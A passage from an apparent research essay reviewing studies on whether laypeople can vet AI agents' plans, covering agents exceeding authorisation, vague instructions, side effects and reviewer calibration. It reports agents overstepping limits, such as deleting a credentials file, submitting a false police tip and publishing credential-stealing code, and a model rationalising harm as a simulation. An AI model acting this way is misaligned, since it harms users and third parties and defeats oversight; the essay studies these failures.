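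The plan for the hijacked run might have been "open the page and summarise it", which is complete and looks harmless. A careful reader can notice that the plan involves reading text from strangers and ask what the agent could do if that text misled it. But the reader can't know what the text contains, and someone who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to think that reading a page is risky.

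### Authority read too broadly

The largest body of evidence on agents that exceed their authority comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and builds 286 test tasks from them. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed what the user authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post from the user's account.

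The researchers didn't use access controls to block the forbidden actions, because they wanted to see whether the agents would hold back on their own. They also checked that an agent could complete each task without exceeding its authority. They tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. Even among completed runs, 19.1% contained a forbidden action. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high), but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

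Agents departed from the plan more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. The departure rate was 17.6% when the agent met malicious text and 23.5% when it met something ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, or an untidy file next to the one it was working on. This may be because developers trained their models more to resist attacks than to respect boundaries when there is no attack.

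The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. If every run had an independent 19% chance of going too far, about 47% of these sets of three would include at least one such run, but only 24.3% did. So an agent that goes too far on a task tends to do so again, which suggests a fairly stable misunderstanding of the task rather than just random slips.

The researchers built every task around a situation that tempts agents to overstep, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. They also counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. By contrast, Anthropic's monitoring caught Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the model's documentation. However, a completion is a single output, and one run can include dozens.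 The monitoring may also have missed some cases.

A non-expert can help more with this cause than with the other four, because they know what they meant. Someone who reads "tidy up the inbox" in a plan can ask whether that includes deleting. But listing every limit in advance is hard. During an automated test in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it invented a tip and submitted it. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

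### Does a stated plan report an intention?

When people say what they are going to do, we usually assume that their stated intention will help cause the action. If an agent's plan worked this way, changing what the plan is based on would change what the agent does. But a plan could also accurately predict the agent's actions without helping to cause them. Devstral-small, for example, went through mostly the same phases of bug fixing whether or not Liu and colleagues gave it a plan.

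The most detailed evidence comes from models' visible reasoning, the text they write before acting. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing hidden code on PyPI, the public library of Python software. A security company's scanner installed the package, the code stole the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. According to The Decoder, the model had at first written that publishing the package was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because its calendar showed the year 2026.

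Anthropic tested whether the model acted because it believed nothing was real, as someone reading this reasoning would conclude. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. At least in this transcript, then, the model did not have to believe it was in a simulation to act this way, and its stated reason may have been partly an excuse. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", which Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* explains as interpreting evidence selectively to support whatever conclusion lets the model keep working.

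Reasoning sometimes guides behaviour. An internal research model at Anthropic also believed at first that it was on a simulated internet. It changed its mind when it recognised the name of a real company, and then treated that company as off limits. When Anthropic recreated the incidents with newer models, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31–33%. These few cases come from security exercises in which people had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

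Even if a plan sincerely reports the agent's intention, it describes only what the agent intended before the run. Forty steps later, the model is working from a different context, which includes new results and obstacles and may be missing some of the user's instructions. It may form a new intention without telling anyone.

### Which departures should a user want?

If the check on the copied photos finds damaged files, an agent that still deletes the originals as planned will destroy those photos. A good agent would change the plan. The table gives invented examples from the same job.

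| What happens | Useful adaptation | Harmful departure |
|---|---|---|
| The storage account fills up | Stop copying and ask the user | Delete an old backup to make room |
| The site rejects a large upload | Send the photos in smaller batches | Turn off the security setting that blocks the upload |
| The software shortens the conversation | Re-read the approved plan before going on | Delete an album that the user had asked to keep |
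| A note in a shared folder asks for access to the photos | Tell the user about the note | Grant the access |
| The next folder is full of duplicates | Mention them at the end | Delete them |

An agent can do harm by taking a consequential step that the user hadn't approved, or by skipping a check that makes a later step safe, such as verifying the copies before deleting the originals.

The case for letting agents replan is that they write their plans at the start, when they know least about the task. An agent that had to ask for approval whenever something unexpected happened would also interrupt the user constantly, mostly about changes that don't matter.

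A reasonable compromise is to let the agent change reversible steps without asking, within what the user has allowed, but require it to ask before adding a consequential step or dropping a safeguard. Some evidence suggests that asking helps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since more cautious runs might include both more questions and fewer oversteps. The tests also used an AI model as the user. It always answered and had instructions to refuse any forbidden action, so it was a much more dependable reviewer than a busy person.

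The compromise relies on the agent recognising that it has reached a boundary, and many didn't do so in time. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked the user a question and exceeded its authority, the agent asked its first question only after its first forbidden action.

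## What can a plan leave out even when the agent follows it?

An agent can carry out every step of a plan, in order, and still do something the user would have refused. Each step describes many possible actions, and the user approves all of them at once. Suppose the user with the full laptop simply asks the agent to free up disk space, and it proposes this plan:

1. Find out what is taking up space.
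2. Delete files that are no longer needed.
3. Check how much space is free.

In one run, the agent carries out step 2 by deleting installers for already installed programs and clearing the browser's temporary files. In another, it deletes everything in the Downloads folder that nobody has opened for a year, including the only scan of a signed lease. It then deletes a large backup of the user's old phone and empties the recycle bin, because deleted files still take up space there. The bin contains a folder the user put there by mistake.

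Both runs fit the wording, and both would pass the strict check that Oota and colleagues used. Something similar happened when Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two junk files, and an old file with the only copy of a live system's login credentials. Each agent deleted a different set of files, and three of the four deleted the credentials, but "delete leftover files" would have fairly described what any of them did.

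The harmful run on the laptop depends on several things that the plan doesn't mention:

| What the plan leaves out | In the disk example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Which files the agent will delete |
| Defaults | With no other instruction, the agent goes for the largest files |
| Assumptions about what the user wants | A file that nobody has opened for a year is one the user can do without |
| Side effects | Emptying the bin also destroys what the user put there |
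| False claims about feasibility | The unneeded files may not add up to enough space |

If each of the three steps has four natural readings, the agent could follow the plan in 4³ = 64 different ways, and the user approves all of them with one click.

### Missing details, and what fills the gap

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code). They varied how precisely the instruction identified the target, from its full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several possible targets. When the agents acted on a full name, they changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest wording, this fell to 8.6%, and they acted on a wrong target in 75.1%. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would do more damage, in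 64.0% of runs when the job affected a shared system compared with 65.5% when it affected a contained one.

An agent may copy a vague instruction from the user, such as "delete the old branch," into its plan. It may already know which branch that is, but the reader can't tell from the plan whether the agent has identified the branch or is going to guess.

Ji and colleagues mostly used small models, but larger ones have trouble with gaps too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent should carry out one version and stop or ask about the other. When the difference was a missing parameter, Gemini 3.1 Pro got both versions right in 69.4% of pairs, GPT-5.5 in 60.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 55.3%. When the requested action was ambiguous, the figures were 33.3%, 33.3% and 50.0%. Each category had only 30–39 pairs, so the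 differences between models are uncertain.

An agent that doesn't ask has to fall back on something, and it can be arbitrary. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, studied moments in simulated customer-service and office tasks when the agent had two useful pieces of information to look up, A and B, and could start with either. They gave it a plan that put A first, a plan that put B first, or no plan, and recorded what it looked up. They then compared the probabilities of choosing A:

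$$D_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(P_B) \qquad R_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing)$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two plans and $\varnothing$ means no plan. $D_A$ measures how much the plan's stated priority matters, and $R_A$ measures how much having a plan at all matters. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan, so $R_A$ is about 6 percentage points and $D_A$ is about 91. $R_A$ is small because the A-first plan asked for what the agent usually did anyway. Someone who looked only at $R_A$ would wrongly conclude that the agent hardly responds to plans, a mistake Li and colleagues call the default trap.

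Next, they tested where the default came from. In 40 tasks where the agent had a list of a customer's orders or reservations, they made A the first record and B the last, then reversed the list and changed nothing else. Without a plan, the share of runs in which the agent chose A fell by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points after the reversal, depending on the model and the type of task. For Luna in the retail tasks, it fell from 96.7% to zero. When a plan stated a priority, the agents almost always followed it in either order.

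A choice the plan leaves open may depend on how a website happens to sort its results, and a few extra words in the plan could settle it. Agents followed these plans much better than Devstral-small followed a reordered bug-fixing plan, probably because looking up either record first didn't conflict with the models' habits.

Li and colleagues measured what the agent looked up but did not measure what it changed. In the retail and airline tasks they ran to the end, stating a priority made no clear difference to success. Starting with the wrong reservation does no harm if the agent reads both before cancelling one. The default does harm when the agent acts on the first record that seems to fit.

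### What the user never said

Users also leave out limits, often because they seem obvious. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and tested five models in four agent programs, in 20,160 runs total. Every run was judged by the full instructions, including the parts the agent hadn't seen.

| Missing from the instructions | Task completed | Limits respected | Both |
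|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually leaves the work unfinished, which the user will notice. When the limits were missing, the agents completed the task as often as before, but every completed run broke a limit.

The 4.7% is a harsh measure because the agents didn't know the rules, and the researchers had deliberately given them tools that could break those rules. The agents could have asked about the rules but rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every question they asked had received a complete answer, the agents would have respected the limits in only 9.4% of these runs.

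Real requests have such gaps even when no one has removed anything. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares 163 requests for changes to open-source software with what the developers eventually did. On average, a request left 4.53 important points unstated. One user complained that a program removed spaces when importing TSV files, a format for tables, but didn't say that imports of CSV files, a similar format, should keep working as before. A plan to "stop the importer from removing spaces" could describe either the correct fix or one that changes CSV imports.

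Three coding agents, each paired with six models, resolved only 31.5% of the requests on average. An AI model compared each failed run with reference requirements and plans to identify the earliest stage where the run went wrong. Its answer matched the human reviewers' in 46 of 50 cases. Depending on the agent and model, 24.5–46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement, and 5.5–17.8% failed because of bad planning.

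The agents were also better at working out where to make a change than at identifying the constraints and testing it required. Claude Code's runs covered 79.7% of the reference points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to do it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and testing. Coverage fell in the same order for Codex and OpenCode. But OpenCode had the lowest coverage of the three and resolved slightly more requests than the others. An agent may respect a constraint it never writes down, so a gap in the plan doesn't prove the agent has overlooked something.

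### Side effects

A plan normally lists what the agent means to achieve, so it can leave out side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives examples such as adding items to a shopping cart or enrolling the user in services without being asked. It recommends a separate search for side effects after the run, because people who write grading criteria in advance often can't anticipate them. A user reading a plan has the same difficulty and usually has less experience than the people who write the criteria.

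How far the effects spread depends partly on what the agent changes. In most of the job categories that Ji and colleagues tested, the agent had to change one self-contained thing, such as a file or a branch, and it went beyond the necessary scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs. In the two categories where changes went through a shared system, such as the one that directs a website's traffic, it did so in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs. A plan may describe both kinds of change in equally modest words. For example, a reader can't tell from "update the route" who else depends on that route.

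Some harm arises only when two harmless facts combine. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards of this kind, including allergies and drug interactions. For example, a user might approve an order of peanut curry for Friday's dinner before the agent reads an email in which a guest mentions a peanut allergy. The user could not have seen the danger in the plan. The tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) also begin with harmless instructions, and the harm appears only while the agent is working.

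### Plans that can't work, and good plans that fail

An agent that proposes a plan implies that the plan is possible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Each task also had a formal model, hidden from the agent, with exact rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. In the hospital tasks, for instance, a transfer leaves a dirty bed behind, which later steps have to take into account. Software could use these rules to check every step without relying on anyone's judgement.

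Researchers tested four models in 1,800 runs, using six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three kinds of agent that acted step by step. Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of the complete plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 77.5% of these tasks. The same model solved at most 40% when it acted step by step, although it could have inspected the situation before acting. Across all models, the step-by-step agents inspected the situation before only 7.3% of their actions.

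Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. The systems recognised this in 32 of the 360 runs on those tasks, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once. The task was impossible in 18.6% of the 1,767 runs where the system did not say so, compared with 20% of all runs, so the fact that a system went ahead was almost no evidence that the task could be done.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that don't reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better. In *AgentAbstain*, some pairs tested whether a model would notice that it lacked a necessary tool, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the right decision in both versions of 96.7% of them. No model exceeded 40% on the pairs where conflicting evidence emerged during the run.

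When a plan wrongly assumes that a later step is possible, the order of its steps can cause a loss. In one *AgentAbstain* task, models had to cancel an existing flight and make a new booking, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. "Cancel the flight, then book the next one" is safe only if the agent has already confirmed that it can make the second booking, but the plan looks complete without that check.

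A correct plan doesn't show how well the agent will carry it out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested execution separately from planning by giving agents sound plans, based on annotations by human experts, for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano completed every step in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Because the plans were sound, planning errors can't explain most of these failures, though the models were small and an AI model judged their success.

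Some of the mistakes also took the agent beyond what a user would expect from the plan. About one in six of GPT-5 nano's actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use. If the agent was supposed to stay on a shop's own website, a user who approved the step "find the store's opening hours" might get hours from a different site.

### Short enough to read, complete enough to check

A plan that leaves less out quickly becomes long. Zhou and colleagues wrote reference plans detailed enough for a coding agent to reproduce what the developers had done. These plans averaged 2.06 steps and 11.80 constraints, and one had 50 constraints. A user who reads only the steps misses most of what makes the plan correct, but checking the constraints too means going through about a dozen technical conditions for one fairly small change.

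*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal, would require each step of a plan to list the capabilities it needs, its inputs, its outputs and its expected side effects. A six-step plan would have 24 entries, plus rules for handling failures. This would suit software that checks plans automatically, but few people would read it all before letting an agent tidy their laptop.

A more detailed plan doesn't always tell the user more. Jia and colleagues told their AI grader to treat "Retrieve the commit history from GitHub" as a flawed step because it doesn't name a tool, and to prefer a version that does. Naming the tool can stop an agent from making up the result, but it means nothing to most laypeople. Aghzal and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano's own plans averaged 5.51 steps, compared with 3.04 for the expert-based ones. A user would also have to check the 29.4% of GPT-5 nano's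 steps that matched nothing in the experts' plans.

A plan works better if it includes only the details that could change the user's decision. A few lines about limits can also greatly affect what the agent does. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code with prompts that were identical except for whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. With the statement, no runs included out-of-scope actions. Without it, 17.1% did.

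But someone has to decide which details matter, and an agent that mistakes the credentials file for junk won't flag it. So the plan should name the files as well as give the agent's opinion of them, because the user may recognise one that the agent has misjudged. This works when there are five files, but a list of five thousand is too long for the user to check.

### Showing the plan in stages

An agent could avoid some of this trade-off by gathering information before it asks for approval. For the full laptop, it would scan the disk without changing anything, then show the user which files it wants to delete and wait for approval. Instead of "files that are no longer needed", the user would see a list with names and sizes, and could tell whether deleting them would free enough space. For the flight, the agent would find a suitable seat before proposing to cancel anything.

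Some evidence suggests that agents write better plans after exploring the website they will use. When Aghzal and colleagues let agents explore a website and revise their plans once, GPT-5 nano completed substantially more steps and more tasks. However, the revised plans were less like the experts' plans, and the share of steps with no counterpart in an expert plan rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. A plan that works better for the agent may be harder for a person to recognise as sound.

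Staging doesn't reduce the total reading, and it adds interruptions. It can also hide problems that come from a combination of facts, since the user might approve the peanut curry at one stage and see the guest's email at another. And some information, such as a fee that a website adds once the user has paid a deposit, becomes available only after a commitment.

Staging also relies on the agent to report what it finds. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem emerged during the run, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. If the agent shows only a new proposal at the next stage, the user may never see that information. The software would have to show the findings themselves, which again gives the user more to read.

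## Can people without expertise tell a sound plan from a flawed one?

Even when a plan discloses the harmful step, the user has to recognise it. In the most direct experiment on this question, people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

The share of flawed plans that a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of skill, since someone who rejects everything catches every flaw. The difference between two approval rates is more useful:

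$$G = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{sound plan}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{flawed plan})$$

A perfect reviewer has a $G$ of 1. If $G$ is 0, the reviewer's approval is unrelated to the plan's quality, so when 10% of an agent's plans are flawed, 10% of the plans the reviewer approves are flawed too.

### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked through six tasks with an agent. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out with simulated tools. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions as it worked, one could do both and one could do neither.

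The researchers deliberately chose three tasks with sound starting plans and three with flawed ones. They scored every plan from 1 to 5, where a 5 meant that it covered all the requirements and gave all the necessary details. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Calibrated trust in the plan is then

$$CT_p = \mathbb{1}[\text{yes},\ q = 5] + \mathbb{1}[\text{no},\ q < 5]$$

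where $q$ is the plan's score and each bracket counts as 1 if both conditions in it hold and 0 otherwise. A participant gets 1 for trusting a perfect plan or distrusting an imperfect one.

Average calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the tasks with sound plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the tasks with flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. The high scores on sound plans don't show that people judged those plans well, because someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 1 on each sound plan and 0 on each flawed one. That person would average 0.50, the same as the average across all participants and tasks.

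The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans give the clearest comparison, because they all judged the same six texts. The published averages for this group imply that they trusted both the flawed and the sound plans 87% of the time, so $G$ was zero. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056.

The table covers the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

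| Task | Flaw in the plan | Plan score | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | A last step that none of the agent's tools could perform | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | None | 5 | 94% | 95% |
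| Booking flights | None | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | None | 5 | 81% | 6% |

These flaws are unusual because they depend on how the software carried out a plan, turning each main step into exactly one action. In the currency task, the agent's plan put buying euros and selling dollars under the same step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step, but the plan was complete when read as ordinary English. To object to it, a participant had to think about how the software would turn the text into actions. This is a fair test of whether non-experts can foresee what an agent will do, but weaker evidence of whether they would notice a mistake that is plain from the text, such as a plan to delete the wrong photo album.

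The scoring also has a weakness, because the question was about the outcome but He and colleagues compared the answers with the quality of the plan. On the credit card task, 78% of the automatic runs ended correctly, yet a participant who said yes was counted as having misplaced trust. But trust didn't follow the outcomes either. People trusted the currency plan, which never worked, slightly more often than the flight plan, which nearly always worked.

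People can judge a plan correctly and still get a wrong result, as the trip to Japan shows. The plan was to propose several itineraries, ask the user to select one, and book hotels for at most 10,000 yen a night. When the plan ran automatically, the agent selected an itinerary itself, usually one that didn't match the request, and then booked hotels to match that itinerary. The 81% who trusted this plan were right by the researchers' standard, but almost all of them got the wrong trip. In the two groups that could correct the agent's actions, the share of correct trips rose to only 22–23%. Across the whole experiment, plans with a perfect score still led to a wrong result about a third of the time, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or attempted an action that the software couldn't run.

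Editing didn't solve the problem. It raised the average score of the worst plan, the one for the currency exchanges, from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. That plan needed a step split in two, but only 10–13% of those who could edit it ended up with both exchanges done. Over the whole experiment, participants used the split button 126 times and the delete button 394 times. They also damaged plans that had been fine, and the average score over all six tasks fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. These results are what one would expect if participants couldn't tell which plans needed editing.

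The extra control also took effort, and people involved in both planning and execution reported the highest workload on a standard questionnaire. Involvement in planning affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution affected effort and people's sense of how well they had done. Those who could edit the plans were less confident in them, but no better at judging which ones to trust. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

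The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations behind the models of 2026. Today's agents would probably avoid most of these flaws, and it is unclear whether people would find the remaining ones easier or harder to see. Participants also had little at stake because the tasks were simulated. They could not lose money or end up in the wrong hotel, and they earned five pence for each good plan or correct result.

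Flaws may be easier to spot when spotting them takes no knowledge of software. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI tool's plans for five writing tasks. One plan contained an illogical step, another lacked an essential step, and a third was padded with irrelevant ones. Participants also saw the draft that the tool had written from each plan, so they had more information than someone approving a plan in advance. In the raw results, they judged the three flawed plans less accurately than the two sound ones. But the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, shows a difference in the opposite direction, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

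### When the work is done and looks fine

People might do better with finished work, which they can inspect and test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect in two, and had a silent defect in two. Code with a visible defect failed the built-in checks and came with a comment explaining the problem, while code with a silent defect passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

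Participants readily identified the visible defects, though they could not hand in the code until it passed the checks. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review caught the defect.

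Most of these people did check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

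(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.) The largest drop came between making any check and making one that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund and know that the total should be zero.

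Someone approving a plan has the same difficulty and also can't run anything, so they would have to notice from the words "add up each member's charges" that refunds are missing. On the other hand, a plan is shorter than the code and written in ordinary language. Because of these differences, the 39% can't be used as an estimate of the share of flaws people would catch in plans.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the difference could partly be chance. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them which of their earlier solutions had failed, though practice may explain some of the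 improvement. Users of real agents often get no such feedback, because a silent defect can stay hidden long after they have approved the work.

### Does expertise help?

A search found no experiments in which experts and novices judged the same agent plans. The closest evidence compares people with different amounts of experience, and it is mixed.

In the study of everyday tasks, He and colleagues asked participants to rate their experience with language models and with automated assistants. Participants who reported more experience trusted the agent more, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.41 depending on the question, but their trust in its plans was not meaningfully better calibrated (a correlation of 0.053 for both ratings). The ratings covered only AI, and the researchers did not measure how much participants knew about foreign exchange or credit cards. Self-ratings of experience can also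 hide large differences in what people know.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, skill at Python mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and even advanced programmers only 57%. The study had six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the ordering makes sense because people have to understand code to think of a test that could break it.

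Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a $G$ of 0.23. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted who would judge accurately.

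To see what a $G$ of 0.23 would mean for a user, suppose that 10% of an agent's plans are flawed and the reviewer accepts sound and flawed plans at those rates. About 7% of the approved plans would be flawed. The reviewer would also reject 26% of the sound plans, which few users would tolerate for long.

The two programming studies may disagree because people in *Looks Fine to Me* could run the code, and skilled programmers are better at devising tests. Kaufman and colleagues had people judge assertions in an online survey, mostly by reading and reasoning. Approving a plan is more like the survey task, so expertise might help less with plans than with finished work. But everyone in both studies could program, so neither compared programmers with people who can't read code. A complete layperson may well do worse than any of the participants.

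Some of the assertions came with a comment describing them in English, but on average the comments made no difference to accuracy. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment. That difference could be chance, but the programmers were clearly more confident with the incomplete comment than without one. A plan is also a plain-language account of what software will do, and it usually leaves things out. If the same effect holds for plans, a short, readable plan could reassure people without helping them judge it.

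### The argument from knowing your own goal

Users know what they want better than any expert does, so they can correct a misread goal without technical knowledge. The results above come from tests of a different kind of knowledge, which is the best reason to think laypeople can contribute more than those results seem to suggest.

Misunderstood requests are common. Zhou and colleagues traced why coding agents failed to make requested changes and found that missed requirements accounted for many more failures than bad planning did.

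Some plans also contain misunderstandings that only the user can spot. In the flight task that He and colleagues used, the request mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for flights from London to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. The agent planned to book tomorrow's flights, and the researchers gave the plan a perfect score because it followed the request. An airline expert couldn't tell whether the traveller had two separate trips in mind or had mixed up the days, but the traveller would know at once. The participants lacked this knowledge because the trip wasn't theirs.

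People also have firm views about what an agent may do on their behalf. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave five tasks to 20 computer science students who knew chatbots well but had little experience of delegating to agents. In one task, the OpenClaw agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as a risk, even though sending the email was part of the task. They also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.

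The lowest of those ratings was for the task the researchers considered the most serious, in which the agent identified the final version of a graded assignment and checked that nothing was missing. The students could still check its answer before submitting anything, but they couldn't take back an email. So they saved their caution for the action that was hard to undo and that another person would see, and they didn't need a specialist to tell them it was the consequential one.

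Fifteen of the 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' study asked for better previews, which is good evidence that people want to look before an agent acts. But the researchers didn't show the students a plan or test whether they could find a flaw in one, so the study isn't evidence of how much people would notice.

Seeing a plan can also remind people of preferences they didn't think to mention. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), two methods that gathered users' reactions to plans scored 15.0 and 12.3 on a measure of how well the agent's search matched the plans the user would accept. Asking questions before planning scored 5.3, and letting the agent revise its search on its own scored 3.5. This measure covers only the user's preferences, and a plan that satisfies them can still be unsafe.

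The argument also assumes that people will notice when a plan conflicts with what they know. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, came close to testing this. They asked ten people to find shortcomings in AI analyses of a fictional company's sales. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, and none had professional experience in programming or data science. They read a plain-language account of the methods and results, with the code hidden. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus, so the participants were probably more alert than someone who has already approved several agent requests that day.

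They still missed a lot, including flaws within their own field. When the AI analysed sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of them didn't object. When it looked for the best advertising budget only among amounts the company had spent before, nobody pointed out that the company could spend more. They were better at noticing errors than omissions, which is a problem for plan previews because much of the danger in a plan lies in what it leaves out.

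One flaw came almost entirely from misreading the request. The task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tried only $1,000. Five of the ten readers caught this, which required comparing the request with the method. In a second survey, Virk and Liu laid out a similar account in separate steps, and eight of nine people caught the flaw. When they added two alternative methods under each step, only four of nine caught it. The groups are tiny, but the results fit the more modest form of the argument, that laypeople can catch a misread goal when the plan states it openly and contains little else to distract them.

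The Japan trip was a similar test, and people did badly. The request named the sights, the dates and the day for visiting the deer park in Nara, so checking the chosen itinerary against it took patience but no expertise. Even among those who could step in and correct the agent, more than three-quarters ended up with the wrong trip.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that nobody in these experiments brought a goal of their own. The participants were planning a stranger's holiday, and the marketers were analysing a fictional company. Someone who has looked forward to a trip for months would probably notice a missing stop sooner than someone paid to read about it. The strongest version of the argument therefore remains untested.

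Even if it holds, it covers only part of what can go wrong. Knowing the goal helps a user judge whether a plan aims for the right result, but not whether its steps are safe. In the photo example, the user could know exactly what they want and still not know that deleting from a synced folder can remove both copies.

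## What did computer security learn from people who click through warnings?

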